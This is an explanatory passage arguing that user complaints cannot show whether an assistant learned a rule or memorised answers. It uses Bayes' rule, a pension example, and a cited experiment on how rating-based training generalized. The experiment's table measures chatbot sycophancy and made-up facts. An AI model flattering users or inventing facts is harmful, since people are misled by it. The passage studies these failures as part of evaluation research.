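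The complaints can't show which assistant has learned the rule:

1. Whether people complain depends on what an assistant does, the situation and the people themselves. The assistant's internal workings matter only through what it does.
2. In every situation so far, the two assistants were equally likely to give each possible reply.
3. People were therefore equally likely to complain about either assistant, and their complaints give no reason to prefer one to the other.
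4. The assistants would act differently in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.
5. The complaints therefore don't show which assistant would act better in that situation.

Probability theory gives the same result. Let $M_1$ be the hypothesis that a company's assistant has learned the rule, $M_2$ the hypothesis that it has memorised the answers, and $D$ the record of complaints. Both hypotheses make the record equally likely, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule:

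$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

If the two were equally likely before anyone looked at the complaints, they still are afterwards, even if there were a billion ratings.

Two real assistants will rarely meet the second premise exactly. If a fault has a small chance of appearing in any conversation, enough conversations will expose it. If users would always notice and report a fault, and it doesn't appear in a million conversations, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than about three conversations per million. But that limit covers only the kinds of conversation that took place, so it doesn't apply to people who have worked for 47 years if none of the users had.

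A better reply is that training may still favour the assistant that knows the rule over the one that has memorised the answers, because of generalization, in which learning from some cases affects behaviour in others. When users complain about wrong amounts for many different numbers of years, learning the rule corrects all the errors at once, while memorised answers must be corrected one by one. Training on the same complaint can also change two networks differently even if they give the same answers, because the gradient depends on their parameters. Training could therefore produce the assistant that knows the rule much more often.

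Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment offers some evidence on this. They trained the chatbots only on shopping and then tested them on other subjects.

| | Original model | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Avoiding made-up facts (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusals on privacy questions (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

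Feedback about televisions changed how the chatbots treated private information, so training can improve behaviour that no user has rated. Training can also make such behaviour worse, as it did slightly with immediate ratings. The two chatbots behaved differently in the shop, so the experiment doesn't directly test what happens when chatbots behave identically there. But customers had rated them almost equally at the end of the chat, and the researchers found out which had generalized better only by giving them new tests.

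The reply is therefore about the odds before the complaints, $P(M_1)/P(M_2)$. Developers may have good reasons to think that their training method usually produces an assistant that knows the rule, but the complaints can't confirm that it did so this time.

In the pension example, one question about 47 years would show whether the model calculates the amount or recalls it. A tester can ask it before any user needs the answer, but only if the tester thinks of it. For situations that nobody has thought of, developers would have to examine the network itself to find out. Researchers can already do this for some simple behaviours, but not yet for everything a large model might do.
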